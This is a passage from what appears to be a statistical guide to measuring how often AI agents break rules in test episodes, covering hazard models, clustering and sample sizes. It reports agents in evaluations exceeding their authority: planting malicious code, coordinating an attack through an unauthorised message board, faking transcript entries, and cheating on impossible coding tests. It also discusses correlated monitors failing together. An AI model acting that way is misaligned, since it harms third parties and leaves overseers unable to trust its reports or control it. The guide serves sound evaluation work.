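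The right-hand end of such a curve can therefore drop sharply when only a few episodes remain. If the last remaining episode fails, the curve falls to zero, but that one failure doesn't show that every long episode fails. The number of episodes still at risk should always appear next to the curve.

Many people summarise a survival curve by its median, the turn by which half the episodes have failed. The headquarters' curve never falls below 70%, so it has no median. Another summary is the average number of turns completed before failure, counted up to a fixed limit, which equals the area under the curve up to that limit. For the 20-step waiting task in the study by Bogdanov and colleagues, this average was about 16.5 steps.

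### Hazard regression

A life table can show that risk rises, but it can't easily separate the turn number from everything else that changes as a task goes on. A discrete-time hazard regression can examine several factors together. Bogdanov and colleagues give a clear version of the method, which a test team can follow in five steps:

1. Make one row for every turn of every episode, stopping at the first failure or at the end of the episode.
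2. Mark the row 1 if the assistant first failed at that turn and 0 if it didn't.
3. Add columns for the turn number and for anything else that might matter, such as whether the task is urgent, whether a draft is ready, or whether the software has summarised the history.
4. Fit a logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.
5. Use the fitted hazards in the product formula to find the risk for an episode of any length.

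A 40-turn episode with no failure contributes forty rows marked 0. An episode that first fails at turn 25 contributes twenty-four rows marked 0 and one marked 1. The headquarters' second test would produce about 23,800 rows, 34 of them marked 1.

The regression models the logarithm of the odds of failure at each turn, where the odds are h/(1 − h):

log(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here α_t is the baseline for turn t, each x is a factor such as urgency, and each β measures that factor's effect. Raising e to the power β gives the factor's odds ratio. For example, Bogdanov and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.10 for agents that had to use a self-questioning tool before acting, which means the requirement raised their odds of giving in at any step by about 10%.

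A small change in the hazard can greatly change the risk of failure over a long episode. In the headquarters' test, an ordinary 100-turn task would have a 30% risk of failure. If urgent tasks had three times the odds of failure on each turn, an urgent task of the same length would have a 66% risk.

Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a separate baseline for every step, which was reasonable with 84,540 runs of at most 20 steps. Headquarters has only 34 failures across 100 turns, so most turns have none, and a separate baseline for each would be meaningless. It should instead fit one baseline for each of a few stretches of turns, as in the life table, or use a smooth curve.

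Every factor in a row must already be known at that turn, such as the number of drafts written so far. The episode's final length can't be a factor, because a failure may have shortened or lengthened the episode. The software's default standard errors will be too small if many episodes share the same task.

### When length and risk go together

Headquarters could trust its life table because it had assigned the lengths at random. In most tests, the agent works until it finishes, gives up or is stopped, and the reasons for stopping may be related to its risk of breaking a rule. If they are, episode length is informative, meaning that it is related to the risk of failure.

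Differences in task difficulty are the most common reason. Suppose a test contains 900 easy tasks that end at turn 20, with a constant hazard of 0.02% per turn, and 100 hard tasks that last 100 turns, with a constant hazard of 0.2%. A life table that combines them shows a hazard of about 0.04% for the first 20 turns and 0.2% afterwards. Risk appears to jump fivefold at turn 21 because the easy tasks have ended, although no task became riskier as it went on.

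The combined table predicts a 15% risk over 100 turns. The true risk is 18% for a hard task and would be 2% for an easy task if one lasted that long. A headquarters that misread the jump might also split its hard tasks into 20-turn pieces. This would not reduce the risk, because every turn of a hard task is equally risky.

Some tests build this problem into their design. *MemRiskBench* (2026) has 120 scripted episodes that test how agents handle memory and changing instructions. Easy episodes last 5 to 8 turns, medium ones 10 to 14 and hard ones 15 to 25. The hard episodes also contain more distractions and updates, so if an agent does worse on them, comparing the tiers alone doesn't establish whether length was the cause.

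Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for monitors that try to predict whether an agent will complete its task. Researchers usually score such a monitor by pairing failed runs with successful ones and counting how often it rates the failed run as riskier. In the data analysed in the paper, more than 99.93% of the pairs were runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 94.5%, but it could do no better than chance at telling apart two runs of the same task by the same model.

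Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs by coding agents. Within a single agent's record, failed runs were longer than successful ones. When different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs were often longer, perhaps because the more persistent agents kept going until they succeeded. These were failures of ability, so the relationship with length may differ for rule-breaking, but any pooled comparison of long and short runs can mislead in the same way.

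The comparison requires tasks with both failed and clean runs, and such tasks are scarce when failures are rare. If an assistant breaks a rule in 2% of its runs of a task, ten runs will include both a breach and a clean run only about 18% of the time, and fifty runs about 64% of the time.

### Informative cluster size

Statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the teeth of one patient or the turns of one episode. People with severe gum disease have often lost teeth, so they contribute fewer teeth to a dental survey. An average across all teeth therefore makes the population's gums look healthier than an average across patients would.

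In the test with 900 easy and 100 hard tasks, the average failure rate across all turns is about 0.08% per turn, because the hard tasks supply more than a third of the turns. This is the rate for a turn picked at random from the whole log. If each episode has equal weight, the average is about 0.04%, which is the rate for a turn picked at random from a randomly chosen episode. Both are correct, so the team has to decide which it wants. To get the lower figure, it can weight each turn by one divided by the number of turns in its episode, or it can draw one turn at random from every episode, calculate the rate, and average the results over many repeats.

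A gap between the two averages suggests that length is informative, but it could also arise because late turns are riskier for every task. Comparing the same early turns in short and long tasks can distinguish the two explanations. In this example, the first 20 turns of the easy tasks would contain about four breaches in 18,000 turns, and the first 20 turns of the hard tasks would contain about four in only 2,000. This tenfold difference in rate exists before any episode has become long, so length can't have caused it. Since a breach may change how long a run lasts, the team should classify each task by the usual length of its other runs.

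### Episodes that can end in several ways

An agent can no longer break a rule during a task once it has completed the task, given up or been stopped from outside. Statisticians call these events competing risks, because any of them can end the episode before a failure does.

A Kaplan–Meier curve that treats completed episodes as censored estimates what would happen if every episode kept running until the assistant broke a rule. A commander may want to know something else, namely the share of real tasks in which a breach will occur. This share is the cumulative incidence. If e_t is the hazard of a breach at turn t and h_t is the combined hazard of all endings, including a breach, the cumulative incidence by turn K is:

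F(K) = the sum, for t from 1 to K, of e_t × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_{t−1})

Each term is the chance that the episode is still running at turn t, multiplied by the chance that it then breaches at that turn. Here, an episode counts as ended after its first breach, even if the run continues. The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates the same sum from a log, using the observed share of running episodes that breach at each turn.

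Bouke uses this approach for agents that may complete a task, stop safely or go beyond their authority. Suppose an assistant always has a 0.5% chance of a breach per turn, and its chances of completing the task or stopping safely vary:

| Situation | Completes, per turn | Stops safely, per turn | Episodes with a breach by turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 2% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Task that it cannot complete within the rules | 0 | 0.5% | 32% |
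| The same task, with an assistant that stops more readily | 0 | 1.5% | 22% |

The Kaplan–Meier method would give 39% in all three cases because it sets the other endings aside. That figure is useful for comparing the assistant's behaviour per turn, but it overestimates how many tasks will contain a breach.

The table also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous even if an assistant's hazard stays the same. In practice the hazard may rise, because an agent with no permitted route to success has more reason to look for a forbidden one. During an OpenAI hacking evaluation in 2026, agents built an unauthorised message board. From OpenAI's published figures, Bouke calculates that agents were 47 times as likely to discuss a task there if no model had ever solved it. The hazard per turn could have risen by much less, because this figure compares tasks and agents may have spent longer on the unsolved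 ones. They may also have had little to say about easy tasks.

Giving a model a safe way to stop can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. Bouke notes that we can't tell from these totals whether the model stopped before it would have cheated or became less inclined to cheat.

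A log that records only how a run ended may also miss an agent's attempts to stop, so these need their own entry. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a misconfigured command kept the task running, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

### Checking why episodes ended

Stopping runs when they reach a budget limit does not harm the analysis if the team set the limit in advance and applied it to every run, but stopping runs because they seem to be going badly can. An agent that knows its limit may also behave differently as it approaches that limit, so results from a 100-turn budget may not apply to a 200-turn one. Bouke found that 79 of the 102 evaluations did not separate running out of budget from failure, although this count includes evaluations that didn't mention the distinction. In 90, it was unclear whether the agent knew its budget.

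A team can test each reason for ending separately:

| Why episodes end | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks finish early | Risk appears to rise with length because only hard tasks remain | Compare the same early turns in short and long tasks, and repeated runs of the same task |
| The agent succeeds | The Kaplan–Meier method overstates the share of tasks with a breach | Calculate the cumulative incidence as well, and report impossible tasks separately |
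| A monitor or a person halts the run | The riskiest runs leave the test just before they fail | In a harmless environment, let a random half of the halted runs continue |
| The agent gives up | The agent may have been close to a breach, or may have stopped because it respected the rule | Record stopping as its own outcome, and offer a way to stop in a random half of the runs |
| The budget runs out | The agent may rush or take risks near the limit | Assign two budgets at random and compare the turns they share |

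If a team can't restart its halted runs, it can still calculate lower and upper limits for the breach rate. Suppose 10 of 500 runs contain a breach and a monitor halted another 15 before any breach occurred. The rate without the monitor would be 2% if none of the 15 would have gone on to a breach, and 5% if all of them would have. If the team would make the same decision at either rate, it doesn't need to find out what the halted runs would have done.

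## How many independent observations a test contains

The headquarters' log holds 20,000 turns and 30 unauthorised orders, but the orders came from only ten episodes, with three in each. The second and third orders in an episode add little evidence about how often the assistant starts breaking the rule, so the log provides less evidence than 20,000 independent turns would. The test team has to work out how much less before it can say how precise its failure rate is.

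### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

The intracluster correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two turns from the same episode are than two turns from different episodes. It is 0 if one turn gives no information about the others in its episode, and 1 if all the turns in an episode have the same result.

For a yes-or-no failure, the team can calculate ρ from two percentages. If it picks a breach at random and then picks another turn from the same episode, 2 of the remaining 39 turns contain a breach, a chance of 5.1%. The chance for any turn in the log is 0.15%. The correlation is the gap between the two, divided by the largest gap possible:

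ρ = (5.1% − 0.15%) / (100% − 0.15%) ≈ 0.05

This sounds negligible, but it applies to every pair of turns in an episode, and 40 turns make 780 pairs. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimated rate. If every episode has m turns, it is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect for the headquarters' log is about 2.94, and dividing the 20,000 turns by it gives an effective number of about 6,800. The team knows the assistant's failure rate per turn about as precisely as if it had drawn 6,800 turns, each from a different episode.

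At 0.15% per turn, 6,800 independent turns would contain about ten breaches, the same as the number of failing episodes. When failures are rare and every failing episode has the same number of breaches, the design effect is close to that number. If all 30 breaches had come from one episode, the design effect would have been about 30, and the log would have been equivalent to fewer than 700 independent turns. If they had come from 30 different episodes, all 20,000 turns would have counted as independent.

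When episodes differ in length, the formula should use the length of the episode that the average turn belongs to, because long episodes contain most of the turns. The planned episodes in the headquarters' second test averaged 25 turns, but the average turn belonged to an episode of about 53 turns. If ρ were 0.05, a length of 25 would give a design effect of 2.2, while a length of 53 would give 3.6, which is more accurate.

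Each type of failure has its own ρ, so the team can't reuse 0.05 for misleading statements or arithmetic errors. The 0.05 estimate is also uncertain because it depends on ten failing episodes, and ρ can't be estimated from a log with no failures. Counting only the first breach in each episode avoids the problem, since each episode then contributes at most one breach.

### Clustering above the episode

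Episodes can form clusters too, in several ways:

| Layer | What the observations share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in one episode | A task and a history | The assistant sends three orders while working on one task |
| Runs of one scenario | The same wording and facts | The team runs one urgent fuel request ten times |
| Scenarios from one template | A structure, and perhaps a trigger | Fifty fuel requests differ only in the depot and the quantity |
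| Agents in one environment | Files, messages or accounts | Several assistants write to the same stock database |

Suppose the 500 episodes had been 50 scenarios run ten times each, and two scenarios had produced five failures apiece. Runs of the same scenario would then be much more alike than runs of different ones, with a ρ of about 0.43. The design effect for episodes would be 4.9, so the 500 episodes would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The clustering of turns within episodes multiplies the design effect further, so the 20,000 turns would be equivalent to only about 1,400 independent turns.

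Running the same scenarios more times can't make up for having too few of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the difficulty of questions is spread evenly. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

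Whether repeats count as independent depends on the claim the team wants to make. Ten runs of one fuel request, each from a clean start, are ten independent observations of how the assistant handles that request, but only one observation of how it handles fuel requests in general. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites related work by the economist Alberto Abadie and others, who argue that the clusters depend on how the researcher drew the sample and assigned the conditions, not on correlation alone.

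During a hacking exercise at the AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic later restarted the model repeatedly from one point in that transcript. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. More replays would make the 83% figure more precise, but it would still describe one moment in one run, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model gets into such a position.

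If a claim concerns only one model, running every episode with that model does not reduce the number of independent observations. But if headquarters wants to know how language models in general handle supply orders, 500 episodes with one model count as a single observation.

### Clustered standard errors

The standard error measures how far an estimated rate would typically fall from the true rate if the team repeated the test with new episodes. A common 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Across repeated tests, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate.

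The simple standard error treats all observations as independent. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster:

SE(clustered)² = SE(simple)² + (1/n²) × the sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over all such pairs

Here n is the number of observations, s_i and s_j are the scores of two observations in one cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If both scores in a pair are above average, or both are below, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

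Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ simple standard error | Design effect | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
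| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | About 700 |

DROP and RACE-H have much the same layout. Yet DROP, with almost three times as many questions, provides only about a third as much evidence, so a tester can't guess the design effect from a test's layout. Both tests measure ability, so these figures don't apply to rule-breaking.

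In the headquarters' log, the simple standard error of the turn rate is 0.027 percentage points and the clustered one is 0.047. Using the clustered error widens the 95% interval from 0.10–0.20% to 0.06–0.24%.

A team can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole clusters, a form of the bootstrap. It draws 500 episodes at random from the log, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a free software library, resamples whole clusters this way. Drawing single turns would break up the groups of three orders and make the rate look more precise than it is.

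### The objection from small samples

Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests are too small for this to hold. They simulated thousands of tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true score, then counted how often each type of interval contained that score. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, both the simple and the clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and the bootstrap also did badly.

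A more obvious fault appears when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width and implies complete certainty. This is common when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.2% per episode, 37% of tests with 500 episodes will contain no failures. The interval for each of those tests would contain only zero and so miss the true rate.

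For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the results. Each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate, θ. A second number, d, sets how close the clusters' rates are to each other, and it determines the intracluster correlation through ρ = 1/(1 + d). In their simulations, only this method came close to the right coverage at every sample size.

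The simulations favoured the Bayesian model because the true scores were drawn from the prior it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true scores and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on the central limit theorem. However, their main simulations made every success rate between 0 and 100% equally likely, so very few simulated tests resembled a search for failures that occur in 0.15% of turns.

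Their default prior for d causes more trouble. Its average is 1, equivalent to a ρ of 0.5, whereas the headquarters' ρ of 0.05 requires a d of 19. Under the prior, the probability of a d that large is less than one in 100 million. Applied to the turns in the headquarters' log, the model would predict more than three breaches per failing episode and estimate the failure rate at roughly 0.3% per turn, about twice the observed rate. A team that uses this model for rare failures should widen the prior for d and check how much the answer changes.

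### Which interval to use when failures are few

The safest course is to reduce each episode to a single yes or no and calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. For 10 failing episodes in 500, the interval runs from 1.0% to 3.6%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, only 2.5% of tests would have ten or more failing episodes, and if it were at the upper limit, only 2.5% would have ten or fewer.

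The choice of method matters more as failures become scarcer:

| Method | 10 of 500 episodes fail | 1 of 500 fails | None of 500 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error across episodes | 0.8% to 3.2% | −0.2% to 0.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Resampling whole episodes | 0.8% to 3.4% | 0% to 0.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact interval | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0.005% to 1.1% | 0% to 0.7% |

With ten failing episodes, the three methods roughly agree. With one, the first method's interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, and the first two methods give upper limits only about half as high as the exact one. With none, only the exact interval is usable. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, another method for yes-or-no results. For ten failures in 500, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%, so the choice hardly matters here. For safety decisions, an interval that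 is slightly too wide is also a less serious mistake than one that is too narrow.

Converted to missions of 50 episodes, the exact interval runs from 38% to 84%, around the estimate of 64%.

Citing the economists Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), Didenko and colleagues give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. Below that, the standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8–12%. The headquarters' 500 episodes far exceed the minimum, but when failures are rare, the number of clusters that contain a failure is a better guide to whether the sample is large enough, so a log with 500 clusters and one failure is still a small sample.

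Clustered standard errors and resampling remain useful when dozens of episodes contain failures. They are also useful for the average number of unauthorised orders per episode, which isn't a yes-or-no result.

Exact and Wilson intervals have their own weakness, as Chandrahas notes, because they assume that observations are independent. In the example with 50 scenarios run ten times each, the exact interval for 10 failures in 500 episodes would be too narrow. A rough correction is to divide both numbers by the design effect of 4.9 before calculating the interval. This gives about 2 failures in 102 episodes and an interval of 0.2% to 6.9%. The correction is unreliable, because the design effect comes from only two failing scenarios.

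The team could instead report that 2 of the 50 scenarios produced at least one failure in ten runs, with an exact interval of 0.5% to 13.7%. This measures something different, the share of situations that can make the assistant fail, but it needs no estimate of ρ.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's exercise covered seven models, and ten of its 122 runs contained an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were runs of Mythos 5. Treating every run as independent for the moment gives these exact intervals:

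| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall rate of 8.2% does not describe any particular model, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The five other models had no failures, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 34%.

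Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have different failure rates even though their intervals overlap. If the rates were the same and every run were independent, a split of failures at least as uneven as nine and one would occur about 2% of the time.

The 19 actions count as fewer than 19 independent observations, because Mythos 5 took 17 of them in only nine runs. If those 17 were spread as evenly as possible across the nine runs, the 19 actions would carry about as much information as ten independent ones. If one run contained nine of the 17 and the other eight contained one each, the 19 would carry about as much as four. The real figure is probably closer to four, because AISI attributes most of the behaviour to one agent's sustained line of activity.

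The runs weren't independent either, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub. This affects both the width of the intervals and the meaning of the rates. Suppose four of the nine Mythos 5 failures happened only because the agent found these leftovers. Without those four runs, 5 of 39 failed, or 12.8% (interval 4.3% to 27.4%). That would be a better estimate for an agent that starts in a clean environment, while 20.9% would describe agents that can find one another's leftovers. The 2% figure for the difference between the two models would no longer hold.

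A team can separate the two rates if it records when each run started and what earlier material the agent read. Runs that began before the first trace appeared could not have been influenced this way. AISI's failures all occurred between 25 and 28 July, so the order of events within a few days could matter a lot.

All 122 runs also concerned a single hacking challenge, set up on two simulated networks, and several runs shared the same faulty prompt. Even if the runs had been perfectly isolated, they couldn't show how much the failure rate varies from one challenge to another. AISI's follow-up has the same limit. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replications of the original evaluation, which can keep agents apart but still start from the same challenge.

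### When hundreds of agents share an environment

A much larger cluster formed when OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised message board during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. Agents used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

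Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, a rate of 58%. An interval that treats their decisions as independent, about 56% to 61%, is too narrow because the agents influenced one another. One agent found a way in, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined.

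In a cluster of 1,200 agents, even a small correlation removes most of the evidence. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is about 13, and the agents provide as much information as about 92 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much as about two independent agents.

METR's other counts also show that the agents influenced one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Agents on the board also developed and shared a method for faking entries in their own transcripts, and about 7% of the agents in METR's dataset used it. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group's experiments, so how one run ended could depend on agents in other runs. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools to sort this material and describes them as often unreliable, but the dependence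 between runs is too strong for this imprecision to matter much.

The sampling unit for estimating how often agents join such an attack is the whole environment, so OpenAI's evaluation supplies only one observation. The exact 95% confidence interval for one failure in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%. METR
investigated this environment because an attack had happened there, so even that interval overstates what the incident tells us about frequency. The incident shows only that agents can join such an attack.

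Other failures in the same incident can be counted per agent. Many agents began looking for ways to cheat before they discovered the board, usually because they had received an impossible task. No other agent had influenced them yet, so a tester could count these early attempts separately, after grouping agents that had the same task. Anything an agent did after reading the board should be counted as part of the group's behaviour.

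The environment is the sampling unit when one agent's actions can change what another agent sees before that second agent fails. A shared database, message channel or user account makes this possible. Agents labelled as isolated can still affect one another. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes but found one another through a shared service for installing software, and AISI's agents met on a public website. A test team should list every service that two runs can reach, and either reset it between runs or treat all the runs that used it as one cluster.

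### Several assistants on one mission

The estimate of 64% per mission assumes that the 50 supply tasks don't affect one another. Suppose five copies of the logistics assistant share the work and can see each other's orders. One sends an order without approval, and the others take it as a precedent.

The effect on the estimate depends on how the team measured the 2% failure rate per task. If it tested each task in isolation, the chance of at least one unauthorised order stays at 64%, because breaches can't spread until one assistant breaks the rule. But if each original breach leads to breaches in two more tasks, the average number of failing tasks per mission rises from one to three.

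If the team measured the 2% in a shared environment, the rate already includes breaches that spread. Failures then cluster, so fewer missions contain one. Suppose the team runs ten missions of 50 tasks each, and all ten failing tasks occur in two missions. The rate per task is still 2%, but only 20% of the missions contain a failure. The mission is now the sampling unit, so the test has ten observations instead of 500, and the exact 95% interval for the share of missions with a failure runs from 2.5% to 55.6%.

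Assistants can also fail together without communicating. Five copies of one model have the same dispositions, so an urgent message from a senior officer might push all of them towards the same breach.

Shared dispositions weaken any plan to have one assistant check another. Suppose the first assistant tries to send an unauthorised order in 2% of tasks, and a second assistant, asked to block such orders, fails to do so in 2% of tasks. If each fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail on the same task is:

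p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two assistants' failures are independent, an unauthorised order gets through in 0.04% of tasks, or one in 2,500. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, it gets through in about 1%, or 25 times as often. Headquarters can't learn ρ by testing the assistants separately, because each would fail 2% of the time whatever the correlation. It has to run them together on the same tasks and count how often both fail. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, so a checker might also be more lenient when it knows it is reviewing another AI agent than when it believes it is reviewing a person.

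## Planning how many episodes to run and how long they should be

The headquarters' assistant sent orders without approval in 2% of its test episodes. Suppose the developer rewrites the assistant's instructions and asks for a new test. The team has to decide how many episodes it needs to show that the new version is safe, and how long each should last.

### How many clean episodes support a claim

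If the chance of a failure is p per episode, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The team wants n to be large enough that luck of this kind would occur at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, n is just over 298, so 299 clean episodes support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the assistant fails in at most 1% of episodes. The 95% confidence means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 299 episodes cleanly in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team believed before the test.

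For small values of p, the number of clean episodes needed is close to 3/p, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 and a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The formula gives a one-sided limit, whereas the usual exact interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Bringing the top of that interval down to 1% takes 368 clean episodes.

The commander needs a limit per mission. To support a limit of 1% per 50-episode mission, the test needs either 299 clean missions or about 14,900 independent clean episodes, since the corresponding limit per episode is 0.02%. Both options require about the same number of episodes, but separate episodes can run in parallel. Even if the original 500 episodes had all been clean, they would have been compatible with a breach in up to 26% of missions.

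### Allowing for a failure

A test that allows no failures is the smallest that can support the claim, but it rejects many good assistants. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, at least one failure will occur in 45% of 299-episode tests. Allowing one or two failures makes the test longer and fairer:

| Failures allowed | Episodes for a 1% limit | Chance that an assistant with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
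|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 299 episodes, sees one failure and then continues to 473, the assistant gets two chances to pass. An assistant that fails in 1% of episodes would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A two-stage plan can allow for this in advance. The team runs 368 episodes and accepts the assistant if all are clean. If exactly one fails, the team runs another 129 and accepts the assistant if those are all clean. A second failure at any point ends the test, and the team rejects the assistant. An assistant with a 1% failure rate passes just under 5% of the time, and one with a 0.2% rate passes 75% of the time.

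Showing that the new version is better than the old one is a separate aim and may need more episodes. Chandrahas's software library includes a calculator for such comparisons. Under the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 episodes of each version.

### Trading the number of episodes against their length

If the hazard is the same on every turn, only the total number of turns matters. Establishing a 1% limit on the failure rate per 40-turn episode takes about 11,900 turns without a failure, which the team could divide into 1,193 episodes of 10 turns, 299 of 40 or 60 of 200.

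If the hazard changes during an episode, the division matters. The cumulative hazard, H(L), measures the risk that has built up over the first L turns, and the chance of getting through them cleanly is e^(−H(L)). Suppose it grows as a power of length:

H(L) = c × L^k

Here c sets the overall level of risk, and k sets how the hazard changes, as in the Weibull distribution. To support a 1% limit for 40-turn episodes, a team that runs episodes of length L needs this many clean ones:

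n = 298 × (40/L)^k

| Pattern of risk | 20-turn episodes | 40-turn episodes | 80-turn episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard, k = 0.7 | 485 | 299 | 184 |
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 597 | 299 | 150 |
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 1,193 | 299 | 75 |

When the hazard rises over the course of an episode, the team needs fewer turns in total if it runs long episodes. With k = 2, it needs 6,000 turns in 80-turn episodes but almost 24,000 in 20-turn ones. Short episodes are more efficient when the hazard falls. With k = 0.7, the team needs 9,700 turns in 20-turn episodes and 14,700 in 80-turn ones.

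These savings depend on knowing k. Suppose the team assumes that k is 2 and runs 75 clean episodes of 80 turns. If k is really 0.7, the results support an upper limit of 2.4% per 40-turn episode, not 1%. The error is about as large if the team assumes that k is 0.7 and runs 485 clean episodes of 20 turns, but k is really 2.

The team can't estimate k from a test with no failures, because that result is consistent with every value. It needs failures at several lengths, perhaps from an older version of the assistant. In the headquarters' earlier test with randomly assigned lengths, k was about 2.2 between turns 10 and 30 and about 2.9 between turns 30 and 100. No single value fits both ranges, and the lower estimate is based on five failures. Published evidence is mixed on whether hazards rise or fall, so the team can't get a value of k from it either.

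Adding more runs doesn't help detect some failures unless the runs are long enough. If a failure can begin only at turn 60, because that is when the software first summarises the history, no number of 40-turn runs will reveal it. A million clean 40-turn runs would show that the first 40 turns are safe, but the failure could still occur in every task that reaches turn 60.

### Full-length runs and mixtures of lengths

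Running test episodes at the length of the real tasks removes the need to know k. Suppose the team can afford 12,000 turns and wants a limit for 200-turn tasks. If every run is clean, the 95% limits depend on how it spends them:

| Test | k = 0.7 | k = 1 | k = 2 | All the risk comes after turn 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 episodes of 40 turns | 3.0% | 4.9% | 22% | No limit |
| 60 episodes of 200 turns | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
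| 150 of 40 turns and 30 of 200 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The full-length test gives 4.9% whatever the pattern of risk. The short test looks better if the hazard falls, but it could miss a large risk if the hazard rises.

Mixing short and long runs makes sense when the real tasks vary in length. If long tasks begin like short ones, the 30 long runs are also evidence about 40-turn tasks, because each includes a clean first 40 turns. The mixed test therefore supports a limit of 1.7% for 40-turn tasks, compared with 4.9% for the 60 long runs alone. If the team draws tasks in the same proportions as in the operation, it can estimate the average risk per task without assuming anything about k.

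The team should set episode length by how long runs actually take, rather than by the fewest operations the task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two lengths, since repeated errors can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. A budget of 20 operations would cut off runs in which the agent is struggling, which is when it may be most likely to break a rule.

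Adding turns doesn't always make a test harder. In one run described in the paper, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its workspace. The paper therefore defines a long task by whether its outcome depends on remembering earlier information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors. A supply task padded with idle stock checks would test whether the assistant remembers its rules, but not how it copes when a late delivery disrupts a plan it made 150 turns earlier.

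### Starting part-way through a recorded history

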